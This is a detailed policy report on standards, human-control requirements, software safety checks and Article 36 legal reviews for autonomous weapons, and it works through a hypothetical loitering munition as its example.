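In October 2021, NATO's defence ministers endorsed six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO explains each in a sentence or two. Governability, for example, requires "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The Political Declaration later used much the same wording, including the requirements that systems have well-defined uses and be tested within them. This shared wording makes it easier for allies to talk to one another, but each still has to work out what "appropriate" means for a particular weapon.

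An Autonomy Implementation Plan followed in October 2022. NATO defines an autonomous system as one that "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters", as quoted by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. This definition covers self-driving supply trucks as well as weapons. According to NATO's summary of the plan, allies hope to adopt common standards and doctrine over the longer term. For lethal autonomous weapons, NATO commits in the summary to align with the guiding principles that CCW states endorsed in 2019, and sets no further limits.

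NATO came closer to something testable when it decided to develop an AI certification standard. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each ally nominates one member, began the work in February 2023. Companies and institutions would use the standard to make sure that new AI projects comply with international law and NATO's values. It was due by the end of 2023, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of the work but not its completion.

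NATO planned to base its certificate on a process standard, which governs how an organisation works but sets no level of performance for the product. An auditor might confirm that a company documented its training images and assessed the risks, but the company could still sell an image-recognition system that performs poorly. The standard would be mandatory for NATO's own bodies but voluntary for the allies, who own nearly all the weapons.

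NATO also wants to adopt AI quickly. The board must not create "unnecessary barriers" to adoption, and in 2025 allied leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technological products into their forces within 24 months at most. Shared testing began in March 2026 with a campaign for uncrewed systems in Latvia. Such campaigns may produce common test methods before a committee has written any.

Around 2021, CEPA wrote that NATO had no common standard for developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, and that some members held opposing views on them. NATO's timeline lists no such standard since then. There is still none on the public record, though an unpublished one could exist because NATO can classify its standards.

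### IEEE's defence framework, verification guide and ontology

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose standards include the one Wi-Fi is based on. Engineers and companies write these standards, and states have no formal vote.

IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024) deals directly with defence. It helps people who make decisions about autonomous and intelligent systems, at any stage of a system's life, to identify the technical points they must consider to meet legal requirements and to work out who is responsible for what. This is useful for autonomous weapons because the engineer who picks the training images and the officer who picks the patrol area both influence what the weapon attacks. However, the framework is a white paper, so it offers advice and has no requirements that a product could be certified against.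 IEEE lists no standard and no active project for the group that wrote it.

The IEEE draft guide P2817 covers the verification of all kinds of autonomous systems, including civilian ones. Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026) described it in *Verification of Autonomous Systems* in June 2026 as "approaching completion" after six years, and IEEE lists it as an active project. Users of the guide design their own verification process for single components and for the whole system, based on their needs and resources.

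Components need to be tested both separately and together. A drone's camera, recognition program and flight controller may each pass their own tests, but engineers still have to check what the drone does if the camera freezes and the recognition program keeps receiving the same old image. The guide therefore covers fault management and runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the system as it operates and intervenes if the system leaves its safe limits. The guide also explains how to provide evidence for a licence or certificate.

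IEEE uses the word "guide" for documents that suggest approaches, whereas its full standards contain mandatory requirements. Because P2817 is a guide, a contractor could truthfully claim to have followed it after choosing a limited set of checks. A ministry that wants more will have to specify the checks in the contract.

IEEE 7007, published in 2021, is a full standard, though it takes the unusual form of an ontology. An ontology is a set of formal definitions of concepts and the relations between them that both people and software can use. The definitions in IEEE 7007 cover ethical norms, privacy, transparency and accountability, and the handling of ethical violations by robots. A ministry and a supplier can use them to check whether they mean the same thing by "accountability" before signing a contract, and some people see the standard as a way to build confidence between states. Reviewers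 can use it to check that a design uses the terms consistently, but not to test a robot's performance, such as whether it recognises a tank.

### ISO/IEC standards and the EU's military exclusion

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards through a joint committee of national standards bodies. China, Russia and the United States are all represented in ISO, whereas the 2026 REAIM summit did not have the support of all three.

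The committee's main standards concern AI in general, but a weapons maker could use several of them. ISO/IEC 22989 defines basic terms, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and auditors can certify an organisation against it. Like NATO's planned certificate, this certification covers process, so it provides very little evidence about the software in any particular weapon.

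Two other documents apply more directly to the product. ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure and report the performance of software that sorts things into classes. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, including whether their output stays stable when the input changes slightly. A ministry could use TS 4213 to compare tank-recognition software from two suppliers. Without a common method, one supplier might report the share of tanks that its software found and the other the share of its alarms that really were tanks, so the ministry could not tell which product was better. The ministry would still have to decide how many errors it could accept, and to add trials against an enemy who disguises vehicles.

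For civilian products, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 can give technical standards legal weight. Makers of high-risk AI systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. If a maker follows European standards that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements those standards cover. An ISO/IEC standard doesn't have this effect unless European bodies adopt it and the EU recognises it.

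Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislators argued in the preamble that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. A European company that builds a purely military targeting system therefore has no duty under the Act to meet these requirements, and gains no legal advantage by following the standards. Only a contract or a national rule can make the standards binding on it.

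The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company also sells its recognition software to a police force, the Act covers that use, and a defence ministry could ask to see the records the Act requires the company to keep. The Act also covers a military system later used for civilian or police work. A supplier with only military customers can avoid these requirements, although errors in its systems may be the most lethal.

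### The bodies compared

| Document | Scope | Force | Members or endorsers | What someone could test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | All military AI | Political | 58 states by late 2024; not China or Russia | Whether a system has a defined use and has passed tests within it |
| REAIM Pathways to Action (2026) | All military AI | Political | 45 states; not the US, China or Russia | Whether audit trails and incident reports exist |
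| NATO AI principles (2021) | AI in defence | Political | NATO's allies | Little, until allies add detail |
| NATO agreements on uncrewed systems | Control and data links | Allies that ratify undertake to implement, with any reservations | Ratifying allies | Message formats and interfaces |
| NATO AI certification (unfinished) | How organisations develop AI | Binding on NATO bodies once it exists; voluntary for allies | NATO bodies and willing allies | Steps in the development process |
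| IEEE framework (2024) | Decisions about defence systems | Advice | Individual experts | Nothing directly |
| IEEE P2817 (draft) | Verification of any autonomous system | Voluntary guide | Engineers and companies | Whatever checks the user selects |
| IEEE 7007 (2021) | Ethical terms for robots | Voluntary standard | Engineers and companies | Consistent use of terms |
| ISO/IEC AI standards | AI in general | Voluntary until a contract or law requires them | National standards bodies, including those of the US, China and Russia | Management processes; methods of measuring performance |

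### Should technical standards come first?

CEPA's article argued on practical grounds for a shared NATO standard on autonomous weapons. Smaller allies have little money for research and need to know that what they buy will work alongside American equipment. Commanders may also hesitate to use a weapon if nobody has settled beforehand who may authorise it and who is responsible for a mistake. The slow CCW talks strengthen the case, because armies are buying drones now.

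The case is most convincing for measurement. Governments that disagree about a treaty can still agree on how to report an error rate, or on which events a weapon should log. They would need both kinds of agreement to check compliance with most treaties.

Standards run into trouble when they try to settle questions that only look technical. CEPA, for example, wanted a standard to settle how certain a weapon must be before it attacks and how much collateral damage is acceptable. A weapon's software might score each vehicle out of 100 for its resemblance to a missile launcher. In a trial with 50 launchers, a weapon set to attack at a score of 80 might hit 45 of them and also 12 civilian trucks. Set to attack at 95, it might hit only one truck but leave 20 launchers untouched, and those could go on to fire at a city. An engineer can produce both sets of figures, but choosing between them means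 weighing civilian lives against military advantage, which is the job of those who plan or decide on an attack. An engineer who writes a default of 80 into a standard's annex makes part of that decision for every buyer.

The people who would write the annex are also a narrow group. P2817 has taken six years, and companies that sell autonomous systems can more easily pay staff to sit on a committee for that long than small states or humanitarian organisations can. NATO's rule is to look first for a standard from outside the alliance, so the committee's choices may end up in military procurement.

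Whoever defines the standards for NATO's AI command systems will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces, according to *NATO's digital arsenal*, a 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations. The commentary discusses a nominally open-source American software architecture for drones. European manufacturers complain that the Americans have not shown them substantial parts of the code. A government that adopted the architecture as it stands could not verify exactly what the software does on its own drones, which would hamper its testers and probably its lawyers.

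This loss of control has happened before. When Britain and France supplied Ukraine with Storm Shadow cruise missiles, Ukraine could not at first fire them at targets inside Russia, because US export rules covered the mission-planning software and data. ECFR wants participating governments to have access to the source code, and wants an independent multinational authority to certify and manage it.

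Design choices can also outlast the reasons for them. Link 16, NATO's system for sharing battlefield data, dates from when computers could not process raw radar readings, so each radar shares only the objects it has confirmed and discards uncertain echoes, even though a second sensor might have helped to identify them.

These are good reasons to be careful about who writes a standard, but engineers would still make these choices without one. Programmers at each company would pick the score at which the weapon attacks, and outsiders might never learn what it was, whereas they could criticize a published figure.

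Under NATO's procedure, experts draft the text, but governments can enter reservations or refuse it. This suggests a reasonable division of labour in which a standards body could define how systems are tested and scored and how the results are reported, while each government sets and defends its own threshold. This would achieve little if ministries copied the supplier's figure. A committee of engineers also cannot decide whether a machine should be allowed to attack people at all, however well it measures the errors.

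## Setting the requirements: targets, limits and human control

A defence ministry that orders an autonomous weapon has to give the supplier written requirements for what the weapon must do and what it must never do. Engineers can verify only what these requirements state, so every later check depends on them. The hardest part of writing them is turning legal duties, such as sparing civilians, into measurable limits that a machine can follow.

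### The Geneva measures on human control

Ministries can use the Geneva elements, in the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, as a shared starting point. Under it, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including through the following measures. A responsible chain of command should operate the weapon, and a person should assess whether its target selection and attacks will be lawful. The people in charge should be able to anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not significantly change its own mission parameters. People should also be able to deactivate it in time, unless it can destroy or neutralise itself.

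Some of this was familiar. The group had already called in 2023 for limits on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch.

None of the measures contains a figure. In the last week of talks, the ICRC told delegates that the text sets no maximum area or time for an autonomous weapon (United Nations transcript, 2026). A 5 km square and a 500 km square would both count as limits. The ICRC didn't object to this, because the right figure varies with the weapon, but it insisted that every autonomous weapon needs all the measures in some form.

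Several governments disagreed about the status of the measures. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, and Israel called them practical tools for some circumstances. Pakistan replied that they were not "a menu from which states may select according to convenience". The Chair's introductory wording made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway considered quite clever. Under that wording, a ministry could omit a limit on duration, for example, and still claim to have followed the text.

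The Chair's suggested text that week no longer mentioned the number of engagements. Norway, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it restored, although Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway argued that a weapon's results are more likely to match what the commander intended if it needs new authorisation after a set number of attacks. A limit on the number of engagements is also among the easiest to test.

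The measure on mission parameters caused a different dispute. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty's statement to the group on 1 September, describes the measure as an assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission. Israel wanted to rule out only changes that would violate IHL, since software may lawfully update itself within limits that people have set. Israel's version would be hard to test, because somebody would have to judge whether each change was lawful.

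A version of the measure was still in the text on the afternoon of 4 September, a few hours before adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey then stated its view that the measure allows a weapon to navigate and protect itself within parameters that a person has authorised. That seems reasonable, since a drone is still on the same mission when it steers around a storm, though not when it widens its search area.

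### Requirements for a hypothetical munition

Suppose an army wants a small drone, armed with two guided warheads, to search a 5 km by 5 km square for armoured vehicles. It searches for 30 minutes and may attack at most twice. An operator launches it but does not approve each attack, so it is an autonomous weapon.

The description is still too loose to test. "Armoured vehicles" includes armoured ambulances, which the law protects and which armies often build on the same chassis as troop carriers. The army must therefore list the models the munition may attack, and here it chooses three models of tank. It also has to decide whether the 30 minutes start at launch or on arrival, and whether a miss counts as an attack.

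| Requirement | Rule it serves | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only the three listed tank models | Distinction; limit on target types | Present listed tanks, armoured ambulances and farm vehicles, and count the wrong attacks |
| Never attack outside the square, even if an enemy jams satellite navigation | Precautions; limit on area | Place tanks just outside the boundary and jam the signal |
| Disarm 30 minutes after entering the square | Precautions; limit on duration | Keep a tank in view past the deadline |
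| Attack at most twice, counting misses | Precautions; limit on engagements | Confirm that the drone holds two warheads and releases one per attack |
| Launch only after the responsible commander approves the square, the time and the target list | Responsible chain of command | Try to launch without approval, or with approval from someone who lacks the authority |
| Never alter its own square, deadline or target list | No change of mission parameters by the system | Introduce faults and false sensor data, then compare the limits before and after the flight |
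| Disarm within 2 seconds of a stop command, or 10 seconds after losing the radio link | Duty to call off an unlawful attack; deactivation | Send the command, and separately cut the link, at each stage of flight |

The limit of two attacks is the easiest to verify, because the drone carries only two warheads and a software fault cannot cause a third attack. The boundary is harder to verify, since it depends on the drone calculating its position correctly while an enemy tries to spoof its navigation. The army still has to choose a maximum error rate for the row on tank models.

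The limits also affect one another. A truck travelling at 60 km/h crosses the square in five minutes, so the traffic the commander saw before launch may have changed several times before the search ends. The army could shorten the search or shrink the square to an area with no through road. It could also rely on an operator who watches the area and can stop the munition, which is why the table includes a radio link.

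The law gives some support for the link. Norway said that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, so people must reassess an attack as circumstances change. It added that a decision before activation is sometimes enough, but not always. Singapore objected to wording that seemed to require a capacity to intervene throughout an operation. An air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which is too little time for a person to intervene usefully. The objection is sound for air defence, but weak for a munition that spends half an hour searching for a target.

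An enemy with a good jammer could defeat every munition that disarms when its link fails. The army might accept that risk near a town but not in an empty desert, in which case it should write two sets of requirements and test the munition against both.

### Why "appropriate" control is not yet a requirement

US Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", and the Geneva drafts used "context-appropriate". These terms are useful to diplomats because they are vague enough for governments that disagree to accept. That vagueness also makes them fail as requirements, because two testers can agree on every measurement of a weapon and still disagree about whether it passes.

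If the munition had no radio link, two ministries could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it was under sufficient human control. One could argue that the commander exercised appropriate control by choosing the square, the time and the targets. The other could argue that there is no meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can stop.

States spent much of the Geneva talks disagreeing about when people must exercise control over a weapon. In 2025 the Chair asked them whether IHL always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that delegations still disagreed sharply at the March 2026 session, and that several wanted binding language on "context-appropriate"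 control over a weapon's entire life.

By the last week most delegations accepted that control need not be constant or direct, but they still disagreed about how little control would be enough. Israel said that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. It objected to the phrase "human judgement and control" because readers might take it to mean continuous supervision. But Bangladesh and Nigeria worried that "indirect" control would permit a merely procedural or nominal human role.

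The Chair's solution was to reverse the phrase to "control and human judgement". The United Nations transcript shows that he used that order when he presented the adopted elements to the preparatory meeting. The United Kingdom and Israel supported the change. Pakistan disliked it because "control" without "human" in front of it could suggest that a machine might control itself. Neither version is specific enough for an engineer to decide whether to fit a radio link.

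Pakistan's delegate also drew a more useful distinction between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. The draft allowed indirect control "provided they determine" that the use of the weapon would comply with the law. Pakistan feared that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making this determination in good faith, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Testers can measure capacity by sending a stop command and timing the response, but they can't measure a future commander's care on a test range.

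Replacing "substantially" with "material" does little to make a requirement clearer. According to the United Nations, the Chair told delegates on 3 September that he now used "material" throughout the text because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. But it is still unclear whether extending a search from 30 minutes to 33 would be a material change. The requirement in the table avoids this problem by forbidding the munition to change its deadline at all.

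Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the UK defence ministry's research laboratory Dstl, offer a more practical approach. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), they want people to be able to intervene and the system to require a person's input at particular steps before an attack. A designer can list those steps, and a tester can check that the weapon waits for that input at each one.

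Writing the steps down also exposes gaps. In a working paper, Sari (2026) maps which parts of target verification operators do and which parts machines do, using two configurations modelled on real systems. A similar exercise for the munition would show that the commander checks for enemy tanks in the square before launch and the software checks whether an object is one of the three models, but nobody has the job of noticing that a tank crew has climbed out to surrender. The army would then have to give that job to the operator, with a camera good enough for it, or keep the munition away from places where surrender is likely. The IEEE's framework for human decision-making can help a team find such gaps.

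A weapon can meet precise requirements without achieving their purpose. A munition might pass its test by disarming two seconds after every stop command, yet this would offer very little protection if one operator had to watch 20 munitions at once. Ministries therefore also need the general requirement for human judgement, so that a reviewer can check whether the detailed requirements together meet it. Here the reviewer would probably add a limit on the number of munitions per operator.

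### How MIL-STD-882 decides how closely to check software

A development team can't examine every piece of software with equal care. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, helps the team decide which parts need the most scrutiny. It rates hardware hazards by how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. It treats software differently because engineers can't estimate a program's chance of failure from the record of earlier programs, as they can for a fuse or a bearing.

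The standard uses the software's degree of control instead of probability. According to slides from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, the team starts with a hazard, decides how much control the software has over it, and combines this with the severity of the harm to get a criticality level. Level 1 software needs the most checking, and level 5 software has no effect on safety.

The main hazard is that the munition attacks a civilian vehicle. This would be catastrophic, the standard's highest severity rating, because people could die. The level then depends on the software's role.

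| Role of the software in an attack | Control category | Criticality level | Checking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| It attacks, and nobody can reliably intervene in time | 1, autonomous | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| It attacks, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | The same |
| It issues a command that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | 3, redundant fault tolerant | 2 | The same, except for the code |
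| It gives an operator information for a decision | 4, influential | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |

The munition's recognition software belongs in category 1 if the final dive takes less time than an operator needs to react. If the operator usually has time to stop it, the supplier might argue for category 2, but a lethal error requires the same checking in both categories, so adding a stop button doesn't reduce the supplier's work. It would for a less severe injury, because the required level of checking would drop from 1 to 2.

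In the fourth row, where the army uses the same recognition program only to suggest targets, the standard would require less checking, on the assumption that a person will catch the program's mistakes. Automation bias makes that assumption doubtful, so an army that buys decision-support software could reasonably ask for level 1 checks anyway.

Assigning a level also doesn't guarantee that the checks take place. If a team leaves out the work for level 1, the standard treats the software as a high risk to the whole system. The programme manager can then pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk, which at least produces a record of who accepted it. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* notes that the standard's general requirements are mandatory even when a contract cites it without naming particular tasks. Those requirements include the rules on software.

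Revision E of MIL-STD-882 dates from May 2012, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882*, still lists it as the most current. A working group reviewing it in 2024 found 62 gaps, according to later slides from the NDIA. The US Air Force was to prepare a revision F if the department approved one. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the standard for giving little detail on how to reduce risks of different levels. The paper, which is aimed at makers of military vehicles and other platforms, proposes filling the gap with ISO 26262, a car industry standard.

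Code analysis is the larger problem for trained software. An engineer can check the line that disarms a warhead after 30 minutes by reading it, but no line contains a rule for telling a tank from a tractor, because the software learned that from examples. A supplier can analyse every line as level 1 requires and still know very little about which vehicles the munition will attack. The army therefore needs requirements for the training examples as well as the code.

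### Requirements for training data

Provenance is the record of where each item of data came from. For a photograph of a tank, it should include who took it, where and when, which sensor they used, who labelled it and whether anyone has altered it. Suppliers may draw on army archives, battlefield video, social media and computer simulations. Pictures from social media may be mislabelled or appear hundreds of times, and an enemy could plant misleading ones. The army could require the supplier to trace 200 images, picked at random by an inspector, to their origin, and have independent experts relabel them.

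The inspector needs a contractual right to see the data. Turkey stated in Geneva that nothing in the final report should require sharing source code or training data sets. That statement concerned the duties of states and doesn't stop a ministry from demanding access from its own supplier.

Coverage means that the data include the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. Three tank models, four seasons, day and night, and three degrees of concealment give 72 combinations. If the army wants at least 100 images of each, the supplier needs 7,200, and many of the winter night images may be hard to find. The supplier can collect more or simulate them, or the army can exclude those conditions from the operating envelope. The data must also include objects that the munition should not attack, especially those that resemble tanks, such as tracked excavators and harvesters under netting.

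A high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy in some conditions. Suppose the software correctly classifies 882 of 900 summer images but only 68 of 100 images with snow. It gets 950 out of 1,000 right and meets a requirement for 95 percent accuracy, though it is wrong about nearly a third of the vehicles in snow. The army should therefore set a minimum accuracy for each condition.

Bias is a systematic error that affects some objects or places more than others. If most of the tractors in the data came from large farms in western Europe, the munition might mistake older tracked tractors in another region for tanks, and farmers there would bear most of the risk. The December 2025 draft called on states to do what they can to counter unintended bias, including in data sets. It dealt separately with automation bias, which arises in the operator.

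*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the Chair replaced "detect, correct or mitigate" with "prevent and mitigate". The new wording omits "detect", the part of the job that a tester can most readily check. The Chair also removed a reference to AI models, to avoid limiting the measure to them.

Some observers at that consultation wanted a stronger link between bias and the rule of distinction, which would help engineers identify the errors that matter most. Mistaking a common local tractor for a tank endangers civilians, so it is a more serious error than missing one tank model more often than another, which is a military nuisance. A usable requirement would list the civilian vehicles common in the area of intended use and set a maximum rate of false identification for each. In the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico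 argued that the risk of bias calls for tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat.

### The UK's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, places many of these demands on the ministry itself and covers AI across defence, from office software to weapons. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* notes that the directive applies primarily to government, so it affects suppliers mainly through what the ministry asks of them.

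The directive applies five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They are about as general as NATO's, but the directive adds requirements for governance, safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life. Assurance means gathering evidence that justifies confidence in the system. Under the responsibility principle, a team has to define clearly how people will exercise control. For the munition, that definition could begin with the seven rows of the table, since a statement such as "the commander retains appropriate control" would be too vague.

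Later ministry guidance for industry explains what evidence suppliers should provide. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it recommends "system cards", which record the risks and operating environment of a whole system in one place. A supplier might show that its recognition model finds 97 percent of tanks in a set of images. The system card would also have to cover the camera, the radio link and the boundary check, because a fault in any of them could cause a wrong attack even if the model worked perfectly. Teams have to update the evidence as risks change, and the guidance sets out when to refer a problem to more senior officials.

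These officials include Responsible AI Senior Officers, who reported on their work in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Having named people to refer problems to is an advantage over the Geneva text, which leaves such arrangements to each state. JSP 936 has no counterpart to the American matrix that turns a weapon's autonomy and the severity of harm directly into a list of checks, but a British team could use both documents.

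The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a discussion tool created with Dstl. The public can therefore read that the British ministry must reduce bias and harm, but not how its staff would rate those risks in a weapon like the munition.

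## Reviewing the weapon's legality

After a defence ministry has written its requirements, it still has to find out whether its forces may lawfully use a weapon that meets them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The article leaves each state to decide who conducts the review, how they do it and whether anyone else sees the result.

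### Who reviews weapons, and who doesn't

Article 36 binds the Protocol's 175 parties. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews was for many years one of the few public resources on the subject, according to the law professor Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*. Under the guide, a weapon is new if it is new to the state concerned, so an army has to review even a 30-year-old missile that it buys second-hand. A "method" of warfare is a way of fighting, so a change of tactics, such as letting a drone attack by itself when operators have always approved each strike, can also require a review.

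Some states outside the Protocol review their weapons anyway. The US Department of Defense has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol. Its directive on autonomy requires a preliminary legal review of many autonomous weapons before formal development and another before fielding. In *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), the United States called reviews "a good practice" that helps in applying the law and reducing risks. Reviews also make financial sense, because the rule of distinction binds these states too, and it's cheaper to find a legal problem in a design than after the weapons have been built.

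Some parties to the Protocol have no review procedure at all, Ukraine's delegate said in Geneva on 2 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. He did not name them or explain why. A small country that buys its weapons abroad may have no lawyer who specialises in them, and may assume that the exporter has already reviewed their legality. Relying on that review is risky because exporters review weapons against their own obligations. The United States, for example, has not joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, so an American review could approve a mine that a buyer that has joined the treaty is forbidden to own.

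The number of states that carry out reviews is known only roughly. Liivoja wrote that they appear to be "a handful", and that even fewer have published a review. Interest has grown during the Geneva talks. Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures, France has issued instructions for reviewers, and other states have updated their guidelines. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and the GGE* (2025), Belgium links its Article 36 reviews to a standing commission. Some governments may conduct reviews without disclosing them, so the true number could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to approach 175.

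### From description to general rules

The hypothetical munition from the requirements stage can illustrate what a reviewer does. It is a drone that searches a 5 km square for three listed tank models and attacks without an operator's approval.

The reviewer starts with a description of the weapon and how the army intends to use it. The CCW expert group agreed in 2023 that reviews of such weapons should consider their technical performance, intended use, and possible tasks and types of targets. Here the description would include the blast radius of the warheads, the version of the recognition software, and the army's plan to send the munition against tank columns in open country. The plan matters because the reviewer assesses the weapon's normal, expected use and doesn't have to imagine every abuse; a rifle is lawful even though a soldier could murder a prisoner with it.

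Lawyers should see this description early. The American statement of 2020 recommended consulting them regularly during development. If a lawyer objects to a target list at the design stage, the army can settle the matter in a few meetings. Once the factory is running, a lawyer who objects will face a lot of pressure to find the weapon lawful.

The next step is to check bans and restrictions on particular kinds of weapon, which depend partly on the treaties the state has joined. The munition contains no poison or blinding laser, but it releases two explosive warheads. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans munitions that release small explosive submunitions. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, detects and attacks a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. If the drone counts as a munition, fitting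 it with three-kilogram warheads to save weight could make the drone illegal for a state that has joined the convention.

The reviewer then applies the rules that cover all weapons, which prohibit those that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians and military targets without distinction. The Protocol also prohibits weapons that would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. An ordinary anti-tank warhead is unlikely to raise problems over suffering or the environment, so the review mostly concerns distinction. The ICRC considers a weapon unlawful if its users cannot reliably direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires.

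### When the weapon selects the target

For an artillery shell, the reviewer mainly needs to know how far from the aiming point it lands and how far its fragments fly, because the gunners and their observers are responsible for telling a tank from an ambulance. In an autonomous munition, software does part of that job, so the reviewer needs evidence of how well it performs before anyone launches the weapon. Liivoja contrasts autonomous weapons with anti-personnel mines, which are so simple that even basic legal advice during procurement may be enough to identify a banned one.

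The evidence has to include results from tests that resemble the intended use, reported separately for armoured ambulances, farm vehicles and each kind of weather. The law sets no maximum error rate, and a rate that is tolerable in one place can be disastrous in another. Suppose the software misclassifies one in every 200 tracked harvesters as a tank. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 1 percent with two harvesters in the square and about 26 percent with 60.

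The reviewer therefore has to set limits on use in advance, so that commanders can assess every strike the weapon might carry out. According to the ICRC, armies already use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out, and nearly all of these weapons have an operator who supervises them and can intervene. Mexico told the Geneva meeting that reviews are needed to identify such conditions beforehand. For the munition, the findings and resulting conditions might look like this:

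| Finding | Condition |
|---|---|
| The software takes 1 in 200 tracked harvesters for a tank | No use over farmland at harvest time |
| The enemy builds armoured ambulances on the chassis of one listed tank | Remove that model from the target list wherever the ambulances operate |
| The test reports include very few results in snow | No use in snow until further tests |
| Operators could stop two munitions in time, but not four | One operator supervises at most two |
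| The software cannot recognise a crew that is surrendering | The operator watches through the camera throughout and stops the attack |

Some problems are too serious for conditions to solve. The ICRC is especially concerned about opaque systems, because nobody can limit the effects of a weapon whose output they can't understand or predict. If the supplier can't explain why the munition attacked a bus in one test, the reviewer has no basis for deciding where it would be safe to use, and should send the munition back or reject it.

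The last step is to record the decision and the legal reasoning behind it. The record should identify exactly what the reviewer approved, including the software version, the training data, the test reports and any conditions on use. Those conditions must also appear in the manuals, the training courses and, where possible, the software itself, because operators can't follow a restriction, such as a ban on use in snow, if they don't know about it. Approval doesn't make any particular attack lawful, so the commander must still weigh the expected civilian harm before each one.

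### What the Geneva elements say about reviews

The expert group agreed on reviews early, in the guiding principles that the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019. Principle (e) repeats most of Article 36 but begins "in accordance with States' obligations under international law" so that states outside the Protocol could accept it. Much of the later argument was about such qualifiers. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted the words "in addition to their legal obligations" deleted from the draft section that covered reviews, because it wanted that section's requirements to become the basis for legal rules.

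By September the draft said that states "must" conduct reviews. On 2 September, Peru asked the Chair to remove the words "as appropriate", which might seem to weaken existing duties. The next day's draft omitted them, and Turkey objected. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said this qualifier was what had allowed Turkey to work with "must". She also wanted the phrase "study, development, acquisition or adoption" deleted, because it came from a treaty that Turkey has not joined. The United States proposed deleting "must". India asked only to insert "existing" before "obligations". Panama saw no problem with the paragraph, since it already referred to each state's obligations under applicable law.

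The adopted report covers reviews in paragraph 37. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey interpreted the paragraph's "must" as applying only to each state's own obligations. On that reading, a government outside the Protocol that has never reviewed a weapon could endorse the paragraph and change nothing. Ukraine's delegate was more hopeful, describing reviews as an emerging standard of international law that the paragraph could help develop, whatever the legal form of the final instrument.

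### Reviewing a weapon again after an update

A reviewer approves one version of a weapon, but developers update AI systems continuously, as observers pointed out at the January 2026 consultation that Acheson reported on. Without further review, the approval would soon apply to software that had been replaced, but a full legal review of every update would delay urgent repairs.

A separate clause in the September draft required states to review changes with a "substantial" impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Belgium and Mexico were uneasy about the word "substantial". Mozambique and the United Kingdom preferred "material", and the British delegate said that lawyers who review weapons are more familiar with materiality. The British wording also covered changes with a material impact on a weapon's "anticipated effects".

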